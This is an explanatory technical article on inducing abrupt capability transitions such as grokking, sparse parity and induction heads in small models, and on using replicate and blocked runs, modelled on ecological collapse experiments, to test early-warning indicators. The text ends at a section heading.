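# Inducing known capability transitions in small models to test AI early-warning indicators

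## What did controlled collapse experiments test, and what is the AI counterpart?

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that should change before an AI model gains a new ability. A language model's average prediction error usually falls smoothly as it trains, but some abilities go from absent to dependable within a short part of training. These abrupt rises are called capability transitions, and the error curve doesn't show when they happen. Developers who want warning of a dangerous ability therefore need another measurement. Researchers have proposed many, but Howe (2026) reviewed the earlier proposals in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* and found that none of the researchers had scored theirs as forecasts, with a measured warning time, a count of false alarms and a blind trial on new training runs.

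The most direct way to test an early-warning indicator is to deliberately cause the transition many times in models small enough to train cheaply, alongside control models in which the ability cannot form. A useful indicator should give a warning in the first group but not in the second. Ecologists had already run an experiment with this design on animals.

### The *Daphnia* experiment

The experiment used *Daphnia magna*, a water flea, and its results appeared in *Nature* in 2010. *Data from: Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (Drake and Griffen, 2015), the experiment's public archive, describes replicate laboratory populations. The experimenters steadily cut the food supply for some populations and kept conditions constant for others. The tipping point is the food level below which a population's growth rate turns negative and extinction becomes almost certain.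 The hypothesis was that a population nearing this point would recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down.

A series of population counts doesn't show slow recovery directly, so the test relied on statistics that slow recovery should change. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), a review of the field, lists four for this experiment: the variation in the counts, their skewness (how lopsided the spread is), their autocorrelation (how closely each count resembles the one before) and their spatial correlation (how closely counts in different places resemble each other). All four gave evidence of the tipping point as early as 110 days ahead, about eight *Daphnia* generations. The populations in constant conditions did not show the pattern. Two indices that combined the statistics predicted the tipping point even better.

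The constant-food populations also served as a baseline for standardizing the warning signals. When Drake and Griffen looked for the signals in the declining populations alone, temporary fluctuations from before the food decline interfered. The 110 days of warning therefore depended on having healthy populations for comparison.

Boettiger and colleagues class the collapse in the *Daphnia* study as a transcritical bifurcation, in which the stable population size shrinks smoothly to zero. They distinguish it from the sudden drops that other teams produced in yeast, in cyanobacteria and in a whole lake with a neighboring lake as its control. AI researchers can borrow the design of the *Daphnia* study, but a given capability transition may not have the same shape as that collapse.

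### Why one historical record is not enough

Suppose a lake turns from clear to murky, and old records show that its variance had been rising for years. Researchers would need replicates to learn whether other lakes do the same, and controls to learn how often variance rises in lakes that stay clear. They would also need to know why the lake turned murky to tell whether critical slowing down should have preceded the change.

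There is also a subtler trap in the way such records reach researchers, who study a lake because it collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, named the error after a mistake in criminal trials. In a 1968 California case an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. But the chance of the evidence given innocence, $P(E\mid I)$, is a different quantity from the chance of innocence given the evidence, $P(I\mid E)$. Bayes' theorem connects them:

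$$P(I\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid I)\,P(I)}{P(E)}$$

In a city of millions almost everyone is innocent, and several innocent people may fit the description.

To see whether the same thing happens with warning signals, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that tends to return to its normal size when above a threshold and die out when below it. They held every parameter constant, so no simulated population was approaching a tipping point. Of 1,000 populations, 266 still died out by chance. The researchers selected these 266, as a historian of collapses would, cut each series off shortly before the crash, and looked for rising variance and autocorrelation. Many showed much stronger upward trends than the identical populations that survived.

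This happens because a healthy population is pulled strongly back to normal, so it can cross the threshold only through a quick run of losses. Successive counts in such a run are close to each other and far from the average, which raises both statistics in the final stretch of data. Boettiger and Hastings consider the alarm wrong even though these populations died, because collapse was still unlikely at the moment of the alarm. Experiments with replicates, such as the *Daphnia* study that Boettiger and Hastings cite, avoid the problem because the experimenter keeps the whole sample, including the survivors.

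A recent study outside the laboratory, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026), compared temperature records from bee colonies that collapsed and colonies that survived. The expected trends appeared, but they distinguished the two groups poorly, and a fall in average temperature did slightly better. If the team had examined only the colonies that collapsed, the trends would have looked like warnings.

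Climate research shows why it helps to know what caused a transition. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognize approaching transitions and tested it on simulated vegetation and sea ice. In some runs they moved the driving condition, such as rainfall, through its critical value, and in others they kept it far from that value, the equivalent of keeping food constant. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the classifier scored 0.94 for vegetation and 0.97 for ice. The team also tested it on shifts in large climate simulations that they had chosen only for their abruptness, without knowing the cause. Scores for these shifts ranged from 0.9 to below 0.5. Their explanation is that many of the shifts probably had no tipping point for the classifier to detect.

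### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into a prediction. In one training step, a program passes a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) and shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that should lower it. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the training set. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples the network never trains on, and only a rise in test accuracy is evidence that the network has learned a general rule.

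A network can fit its training data long before it generalizes. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly 1,000,000 to catch up. The team called this late, abrupt generalization grokking, and it has become the standard test case for capability transitions because it takes little compute to reproduce.

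Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes the random initial parameters and, usually, the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds are the closest AI counterpart to two tanks of water fleas. During each run, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at particular steps, and can later use them to take measurements they had not planned.

Weight decay is a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at every step, so that a weight fades unless the loss keeps it up. Power and colleagues found that adding it more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes they tried. The overall size of the parameters is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares:

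$$\lVert W\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In a typical grokking run with weight decay the norm climbs while the network memorizes its examples and then slowly sinks.

Most language models are transformers, and attention heads are the part of a transformer that matters most for early warning. For each position in a text, a head sets how much information flows in from each earlier position. Some heads draw almost entirely on the word just before, and others copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the last checkpoint before a model could continue a repeated sequence, replaced the attention patterns of a few heads with those from the next checkpoint, and recovered most of the missing ability.

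### From populations to training runs

With these terms, the *Daphnia* design carries over fairly directly to AI training. A population corresponds to a training run, and replicate populations correspond to runs that differ only in seed. Extinction corresponds to the event, which is the first time a run meets a fixed criterion for having the ability. Falling food corresponds to advancing training steps, or to a training setting that the experimenter changes gradually.

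The constant-food control is harder to reproduce in AI training. An experimenter can keep the food in a tank constant for 110 days, but if training time is itself the driver, it cannot be held constant while training continues. The control has to be a blocked run, in which training proceeds as usual but the ability cannot form. Howe used blocked runs to build the closest counterpart so far to the *Daphnia* study. He trained 30 small transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language full of repeated passages, where they learned to continue a repetition. He also trained 15 blocked runs as controls. Ten used the same language with the repetition removed, and five used models with a single layer, which are too shallow for the mechanism to exist.

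A blocked run is a less clean control than a tank on constant food. From the first step, the ten runs without repetition were trained on different data from the other runs, so an indicator might differ between the groups only because the data did. Howe found a similar problem in separate grokking experiments, where a promising indicator turned out to respond largely to his own intervention in the training and had little to do with the ability it was supposed to predict.

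The mapping is also imperfect because *Daphnia* populations collapse, whereas a model in training gains a capability. Some AI experiments do produce a loss. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a smaller set of examples. Below a critical training set size, test accuracy fell back to a poor level, an effect they named ungrokking. They explain it by weight decay, which favors whichever solution produces its answers with the smaller weight norm. Memorizing a few examples takes only a small norm, so weight decay favors the general rule only when the training set is large enough. This is the closest published set-up to reducing the food supply, though the team cut the data all at once, whereas Drake and Griffen worsened conditions over time.

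Models can also lose abilities when the training data doesn't change. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained an image classifier without weight decay for about 10 million steps, ten times as long as it took to reach its best test accuracy. Test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. Howe found that the internal mechanism for continuing repetitions in Pythia-70m, a public language model with 70 million parameters, weakened by more than half late in training.

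Ordinary training also lacks a slow outside driver, which is a deeper difficulty. The theory behind critical slowing down assumes that an outside condition changes slowly enough for the system to settle at each level, as the population in the tank does when its food supply changes. Developers often vary the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters, on a schedule during training. But the network keeps learning at every step and does not settle at each value.

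One candidate for a slow driver inside the run is the weight norm, which falls under weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) found that when the norm was free to change, networks grokked at nearly the same norm each time, much as a population collapses at a critical level of food. The experiment then held the norm fixed at various multiples $\rho$ of that value, in runs that shared a seed with their controls. The networks grokked at every level in the main range tested, after a waiting time that grew as $e^{\alpha\rho}$, with $\alpha$ about 7.5. A norm 10 percent above the usual value therefore roughly doubles the wait. This suggests that the norm controls when grokking happens, not whether it does. The comparison with food fails here, because a population with ample, constant food would not eventually collapse.

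Experimenters can instead impose a driver. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, added a penalty on large parameters to the loss and raised its strength in small increments, starting each new model from the parameters of the one before. In a network that classified handwritten digits, accuracy fell in several sudden steps until the model was useless. The rising penalty corresponds closely to the falling food and fits the theory. But no developer would train a model this way, so we would still need to test whether an indicator that worked there also works in ordinary training.

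### Abrupt within a run, abrupt across sizes

The transitions in the *Daphnia*-style experiments happen during a single training run. Much of the public discussion of "emergent" abilities is instead about differences between separate runs. Researchers train models of increasing size, test each one at the end of its training, and find that the small ones fail a task that the large ones pass.

Baherwani and colleagues measured both in the same Pythia models, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints per run. Within a run, the probability the model assigned to the correct continuation of a repeated sequence stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied by seed. Larger models jumped earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs at smaller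 sizes never did.

Variation between random seeds can produce a jump across model sizes even when nothing abrupt happens as size increases. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. Runs tended either to succeed or to fail outright. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result flipped suddenly from failure to success. Results for a single seed across sizes could show a sharp breakthrough or a nearly straight line, depending on the seed. The one real discontinuity came at the smallest size capable of the task, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

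An indicator measured during training can warn only of the jump within that run. Forecasting the jump across model sizes requires estimating how likely a larger model is to succeed, and a developer with one finished run at each size has very little data for that estimate.

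## Which abrupt transitions can be produced on demand in small models?

Testing an indicator requires a task that small models learn suddenly, and some control over when, or whether, they learn it. Modular arithmetic is the best understood task of this kind. Researchers have also used sparse parity, two artificial attention tasks and the copying of repeated text. These tasks differ a good deal in how precisely an experimenter can control when the jump happens.

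### Modular addition

Addition modulo 5 wraps around after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. The full addition table has 25 entries. Suppose a network is trained on ten of them and tested on the other fifteen. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 comes between 2 and 4. The network can learn how the numbers relate only from its training equations. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a Sudoku. A network that memorizes its ten equations has perfect training accuracy but no basis for filling in the rest of the table.

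Power and colleagues tried a dozen operations on tables like this, most of them modulo 97. Grokking was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed the network to generalize. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. For a few operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$, the network never generalized within the training budget, even when it was trained on 95 percent of the table.

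In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network to find out what it learns when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer, with roughly 230,000 parameters judging by its dimensions, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation.

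In the modulo 5 example, the five numbers would be 72 degrees apart, with 3 at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. Adding these angles gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and that position. The correct answer 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4, which are farther away, score −0.81.

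The network can do this with ordinary multiplication and addition because of a school identity:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

It stores the sine and cosine of each number, combines them with the identity, and reads off the scores. With 113 numbers on the circle, though, a wrong answer can lie very close to the right one. The network therefore uses several circles at once, each going around at a different speed, or frequency, and adds up the scores:

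$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The main network in the study used five key frequencies, and only the right answer scores well on all five. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with $k=14$, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.990 on the circle with $k=35$.

Deletion experiments supported this account of the mechanism. Deleting everything except the key frequencies from the network's output scores reduced its loss by 70 percent, so the rest had been slightly harming performance. Deleting any one of the key frequencies raised the loss significantly. Four more networks with different seeds used the same method with other frequencies.

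### Progress that test accuracy does not show

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it earlier in the training run. They used two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while an ability is forming and test accuracy is still flat.

The restricted loss is computed from only the key frequencies in the network's output. It falls when the rotation method is partly in place, even while memorized answers still spoil the full output. The excluded loss is computed on the training set with the key frequencies removed. Removing them barely affects a network that relies on memorization, because memorized answers are spread thinly over all frequencies, but it makes a network that has begun to rely on rotation perform much worse.

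In the main run, the network memorized its training set in the first 1,400 epochs (each epoch was one training step, because every step used the whole training set). Test loss then stayed flat until about epoch 9,400, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually relying less on memory and more on rotation to answer the training examples. Once the rotation circuit was in place, test loss dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 as weight decay removed the memorized solution.

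So thousands of steps of measurable preparation preceded the sudden jump. That is encouraging for early warning, but the researchers picked the key frequencies by inspecting the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually analyze the completed mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching a live run would not yet know which frequencies to look at. Nanda and colleagues mention that one can instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the largest, which they report gives broadly similar curves. An observer would still have to know beforehand that the network would solve the task with frequencies. The team also says it has no general way to predict when the transition will come.

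### Moving or blocking the jump

The same experiments show how to shift grokking. With 30 to 50 percent of the addition table, the networks grokked, and less data made them slower. With 60 percent or more they generalized at once, and with 10 or 20 percent they had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Raising weight decay from 0.3 to 3.0 shortened the wait from about 20,000 epochs to about 3,000. (One sentence in the paper pairs these figures the other way round, which contradicts the caption of its own plot.)

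Without weight decay or other regularization, the networks did not grok, and in a typical run the excluded loss never rose. Such a run seems ideal as a blocked run, since the data is identical and the circuit doesn't form, but a network that has not grokked after 40,000 steps may only be slow. The best-known run of Power and colleagues also had no weight decay, and it generalized only after nearly a million steps. The task and optimizer settings differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

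Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks, guided by the weight norm. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) used two language-like tasks. In the first, a transformer with about 150,000 parameters, trained on just 50 strings of brackets, reports how deeply nested each position in a string is. In the second, a model with about 1.5 million parameters turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lowering the learning rate a hundredfold delayed the second model's transition from about 1,700 steps to about 115,000.

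### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input is a row of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ matter. For example, if the input is (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1) and the second, third and sixth values are relevant, the label is (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1. A network that has found only two of the three relevant positions predicts no better than chance, because the third value is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Finding some of the positions therefore doesn't raise accuracy, which is why the learning curve stays flat for so long.

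Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen kinds of network on this task, from ordinary two-layer networks down to a single specially designed neuron. They used up to 30 inputs ($n$), of which up to four ($k$) were relevant. Every kind could solve the task within 100,000 steps, meaning that at least a fifth of a configuration's 25 trials succeeded at some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a multiple of $k$, so an experimenter can delay the jump by adding irrelevant inputs, and delay it much more by adding relevant ones.

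Barak and colleagues explain the plateau by a small bias in the gradient, the direction in which training pushes each weight. Averaged over many examples, the push on a relevant input differs slightly in size from the push on an irrelevant one. The relevant weights' lead over the others grows a little at every step, and predictions improve only when that lead is large. For a simplified network, the team proved that the error rate is at least 49 percent for nearly all the time before success. The results don't fit a network that guesses at random until it finds the right combination, because a few lucky runs would then succeed almost immediately, and none did in a million trials.

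To make this progress visible, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure distinguished networks learning the parity from networks training on noise. Unlike the restricted loss, it can be computed without knowing the answer. The noise runs are a natural kind of blocked run, because their inputs have the same form but there is nothing to learn.

The parity results also show that the plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two of the wider networks, which used a particular activation function, error fell steadily from the start. An experimenter could use these networks to check whether an indicator responds to any learning or only to abrupt learning.

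In most of these parity runs, the network trains on fresh examples at every step, so it has nothing to memorize, and training and test accuracy jump together without grokking. The same task did produce grokking when Barak and colleagues restricted the training set.

### Two tasks about where to look

Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks to isolate how a transformer learns which earlier positions to attend to. In the sparse linear map, the model sees a row of 16 random bits and must predict a second row of 16. Each new bit is the parity of three of the old ones, and a fixed table $A$ records which three:

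$$x_{\text{new}}=A\,x_{\text{old}} \bmod 2$$

Each output bit is a separate small parity problem, with 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16. A one-layer transformer with eight attention heads learned them one at a time. The loss on a single output bit stayed flat and then dropped, in one case between steps 2,500 and 3,000, just as two heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating on the right positions. One run therefore contains up to sixteen such drops, but they are weaker evidence than sixteen runs because they all happen inside one network.

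Because the experimenters wrote the table, they could also show the model where to look. They added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions and let the model learn everything else. The model then learned smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant bits out of 16, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with it finished in under 1,000. Finding the right positions was slower and harder than computing the parity.

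The second task uses a cellular automaton, a row of colored cells that changes step by step. A lookup table determines each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. The main experiments used four colors and 256 possible tables, and each training sequence followed one table. The model, a four-layer transformer, had to infer the table from the earlier rows. The relevant cells are always three adjacent ones in the previous row, but they get harder to find as the rows get longer.

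Row length therefore controls when the transition occurs. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows produced a plateau whose length grew multiplicatively with row length, and at 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length. The number of lookup tables and the number of colors had little effect on the plateau, except where the task became too hard to learn at all, so an experimenter can change the difficulty of the rule without greatly changing when the jump occurs. The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of row length, however, because the team kept the number of cells per batch constant, and models with longer rows therefore saw fewer sequences at each step.

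Attending to fixed positions helps a model do both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues caution that content-dependent attention patterns may behave differently. Language models rely on one such pattern to continue repeated text.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains an unusual name, "Mara Quill", and later the word "Mara" again. A model that has never seen the name before can still predict "Quill" by finding the earlier "Mara" and copying what followed. An induction head does the copying, but it depends on another head in an earlier layer.

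To predict "Quill" after the second "Mara", the induction head must attend to the position that holds "Quill", but the word itself doesn't show that it came after "Mara". The previous-token head supplies this information by adding a record of the previous word at every position, so the position of "Quill" also carries the information "preceded by Mara". When the second "Mara" arrives, the induction head in the later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next word. This fails if the previous-token head has not yet formed. Because the induction head depends on the earlier head's output, the mechanism needs two layers in a standard transformer.

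*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes this pair as an idealization. In its small two-layer model, two previous-token heads and two induction heads share the work. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closer to the ideal with a much smaller model, reduced to 19 adjustable quantities. Three of them grew large and together formed the induction head. One of the three makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the previous-token step. When the researchers let only those three change, the head emerged just as before, or slightly sooner.

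The jump is sharp in both toy models and language models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on a task where the correct label appears earlier in the input. The models first learned to pick at random between the two labels in view and stayed at that level for a while. Then accuracy jumped to 99.99 percent as the induction heads formed. In language models, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay that could have caused the jump. The jump also recurred when some of the small models were trained on a different dataset. After the jump, the models got worse at predicting what follows a repeated word when it differs from what followed last time, as expected of models that have just learned to copy.

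Experimenters have some control over when the heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation in batch size and context size (how much text the model reads at once) predicts when they form, regardless of model size. Baherwani and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger Pythia models learned to continue a repetition earlier on average. The two findings may be compatible, because Aoyama and colleagues measured when the heads formed, whereas Baherwani and colleagues measured when a model first answered a particular prompt correctly, which may also depend on the rest of the model.

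Whether induction heads form depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues measured how often pairs of adjacent words recur and how reliably the first word predicts the second. They found an effective boundary in these two values, with induction heads forming on one side. This suggests a better blocked run than one with all repetition deleted. An experimenter could use two datasets just on either side of the boundary, which would differ very little even though only one produces the ability.

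Removing the relevant data late in the run would probably not prevent the transition, so the removal would have to start early. *Mechanistic Data Attribution (2026)* masked 95 percent of the training samples in the 100-step window where the heads emerged, and the heads kept developing. The most influential samples were spread evenly throughout training. The paper concludes that the mechanism accumulates steadily until it crosses a threshold, and that no special batch of data triggers it.

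### Predicting the date from the settings

For grokking, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried to turn these separate levers into one formula. He varied four settings of a small network, with 100,000 to 960,000 parameters, on modular addition and division. There were 384 combinations, each with a single seed. Of these, 28 diverged and 297 reached 95 percent test accuracy within 150,000 steps. A power law fitted to those 297 runs gives the number of steps to that point:

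$$T_{\text{grok}}\propto\frac{1}{D^{2.04}\;\lambda^{0.64}\;\eta^{0.50}\;H^{0.27}}$$

Here $H$ is the width of the network, $D$ the share of the table in the training set, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. All four are in the denominator, so raising any of them makes grokking happen sooner. Doubling the data cuts the time to grokking by about three quarters, while doubling the width cuts it by less than a fifth.

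Kataria repeated ten of the combinations with five seeds each, which makes it possible to try the formula out. On addition modulo 113, a network of width 512 that trained on half the table took 1,360 steps on average. For a network of width 128 with 30 percent of the table and the other settings unchanged, the formula predicts

$$1360\times\left(\frac{128}{512}\right)^{-0.27}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^{-2.04}\approx 5600$$

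The measured average was 5,660. The formula is much less accurate for another pair. On division modulo 97, a network trained on half the table with a weight decay of 1 took 860 steps. For 30 percent of the table and a weight decay of 0.3, the formula predicts about 5,300 steps, but the measured average was 11,060.

Errors of this size are common. Kataria tested a version of the formula with added terms for how the settings interact, by leaving out all runs at one value of a setting and predicting them from the rest. Depending on the setting, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.43 to 1.58, and the worst tenth were off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically varied by about 8 percent, so most of the error comes from the formula rather than chance.

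The exponents also seem specific to these networks. Power and colleagues found that near the minimum amount of data, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. Kataria's formula would predict about 8 percent. In Xu's command task, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 multiplied the wait by almost 70, while the formula predicts a factor of 10. The power law is useful for choosing a training budget. It also sets a modest standard for indicators, which add nothing if they predict the time of the transition less accurately than the formula does from the settings before training begins.

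Kataria also reports a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1, above which nearly all runs grokked. Runs below it are not clean controls, since a good share still grokked at a weight decay of 0.1. He conjectures that memorization is stable below the boundary, but the runs were limited to 150,000 steps, so memorization might only last a very long time. Another experiment shows that a fixed step limit can be misleading.

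### Holding the weight norm in place

Truong and colleagues controlled the timing of grokking more directly, by fixing the weight norm. Under the delay law mentioned earlier, the wait grows as $e^{\alpha\rho}$, with $\alpha$ about 7.5, when the norm is held at $\rho$ times its usual value at grokking. They rescaled all the weights of a small two-layer network after every step, starting once it had memorized its training set. At modulus 59, with 16 seeds per level, the median wait was 1,492 steps at $\rho=0.85$, 4,077 at 1.00 and 13,426 at 1.15. The same $\alpha$ fitted all four table sizes they could use.

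Runs held at $\rho=1$ grokked on roughly the usual schedule, so the rescaling itself did not cause the delay. When the weights were rescaled only once, the norm drifted back and the time of grokking hardly changed. The effect of a low norm at the start of training disappeared in the same way, so in this set-up the initial size of the weights, one of the controls on grokking in the *Omnigrok* account, had no lasting influence.

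At $\rho=1.30$ no run had grokked by step 20,000, and the team at first took this to mean that a high norm prevents grokking. But most of the runs grokked within 30,000 steps, and all of them did when trained even longer, somewhat sooner than the exponential predicts. Anyone who used high-norm runs as blocked controls would therefore be mislabeling slow runs, and an alarm in one of them might be correct.

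The law changes with the architecture. In a one-layer attention model without layer normalization, the exponent was about 15, so a norm 10 percent higher makes the delay before grokking more than four times as long. Layer normalization, a standard part of most transformers, rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size, so the size of the weights that feed into it has little effect on the output. In models with layer normalization, holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by a factor of two at most.

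The law only partly holds for sparse parity. Networks again grokked at a characteristic norm that barely changed with the learning rate but shifted with the amount of data. Holding the norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay, so it gave the experimenters no new way to control when grokking occurred.

Where the law holds, two runs can share the same seed, data and history up to the intervention, then grok at very different times. This makes it possible to detect an indicator that only drifts with the step count, because it would warn too early in one run or too late in the other. The method can't test the weight norm as an alarm, since the experimenter holds that norm constant.

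### How the systems compare

Modular addition gives the finest control over when the transition happens and has the best-understood mechanism. The sparse linear map produces the most transitions per unit of compute. Induction heads take more compute to study in realistic models, but they are the only mechanism here that also forms in ordinary language models.

| System | Cost per run | How sharp the transition is | How well the mechanism is known |
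|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | Under 1 million parameters; a few hundred to 100,000 steps or more | Flat test accuracy for anywhere from about a hundred to over 100,000 steps, then a rise to near 100 percent; little or no delay when data is plentiful | Very well: researchers have taken the addition circuit apart and tested it |
| Bracket depth and command tasks | 150,000 and 1.5 million parameters; about 1,700 to 115,000 steps for commands | Usually abrupt; bracket accuracy oscillates at the highest learning rate | Less well than for arithmetic |
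| Sparse parity | From one neuron to a two-layer network; up to 100,000 steps | Near chance for most of the run, then a fast drop in error; gradual in some wide networks | Well: proofs cover simplified networks |
| Sparse linear map | One-layer transformer; about 10,000 steps | Up to sixteen separate drops, one per output bit | Well: the experimenter writes the correct attention pattern |
| Cellular automaton | Four-layer transformer; about 10,000 steps | Smooth with short rows, abrupt with long ones | Partly: the correct attention pattern is known, the inference of the rule less so |
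| Induction heads | From two-layer toy models to language models with hundreds of millions of parameters | A jump within a short window of training | Well in toy models; in language models several heads share the work |

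## How much do identical runs differ?

A statement such as "the network grokked at step 10,000" usually describes one run. With a different random seed, the transition happens at a different step, and when a task is near the limit of what the network can learn, some seeds produce no transition at all. A training recipe therefore produces a distribution of outcomes, and an indicator has to work across all of it.

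### How far the timing moves

The usual measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the ten settings that Kataria repeated with five seeds each, the median was the 8 percent mentioned earlier. His table lists a spread of 68 percent for a fast setting where only four of the five runs grokked. This contradicts his stated maximum of 18 percent, which he gives for a setting with weak weight decay near the boundary of grokking. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of spread. If the timings follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

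Other set-ups vary more. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fitted an exponential decay to the period between memorization and generalization in 13 runs of a small transformer, and the fitted rate had a coefficient of variation of 32 percent. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters to add single digits modulo 10. The transition occurred between epochs 320 and 760 across ten seeds.

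A small spread makes it harder for an indicator to outperform an alarm set to a fixed training step. If a recipe groks at step 10,000 on average with a spread of 8 percent, an alarm that always goes off at step 8,400 would precede about 98 percent of the transitions without measuring anything about the network. To do better, an indicator has to go off earlier in the runs that grok earlier, and researchers can check that only if the runs differ enough.

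### Runs that never get there

In the Pythia runs described earlier, some small models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten seeds did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues counted a model as having this ability if its top choice was the correct token at the final checkpoint, step 143,000. Most seeds often lacked a harder skill, identifying the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary, even at about 124 million parameters.

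The timing in this study depends on the prompt as well as the seed. Performance on different prompts for the same copying skill jumped at different steps of the same run, even though the prompts relied on some of the same attention heads. The team therefore analyzed one prompt at a time. This makes the jump sharp, but an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. For most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump "between one checkpoint and the next" may have taken several hundred steps.

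Ordinary language-model training can split in the same way. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight models on web text with a standard recipe, changing only the initialization and the order of the data. Five finished with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The study's main measure of legibility rates how well a unit's parameters identify the inputs that activate it. The three failed models scored better on this measure, so using it alone to track progress would have ranked them highest.

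Larger models seem to depend less on the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. During training, the predictions quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. They later converged again in the larger models, slowly but faster as size increased, and never did in the smaller ones.

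Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 percent, according to the 95 percent confidence interval that *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) calculates for its ten-seed experiments. For 28 successes in 30 runs, the interval is 78 to 99 percent.

The definition of a transition point can depend on the number of seeds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines its "grokking point" as the smallest model at which all ten seeds generalize only after a delay. A single exception moves that point to a larger model. Exceptions become more likely as seeds are added, so a team that ran 100 seeds could report a higher grokking point for the same networks.

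### The same seed with different rounding

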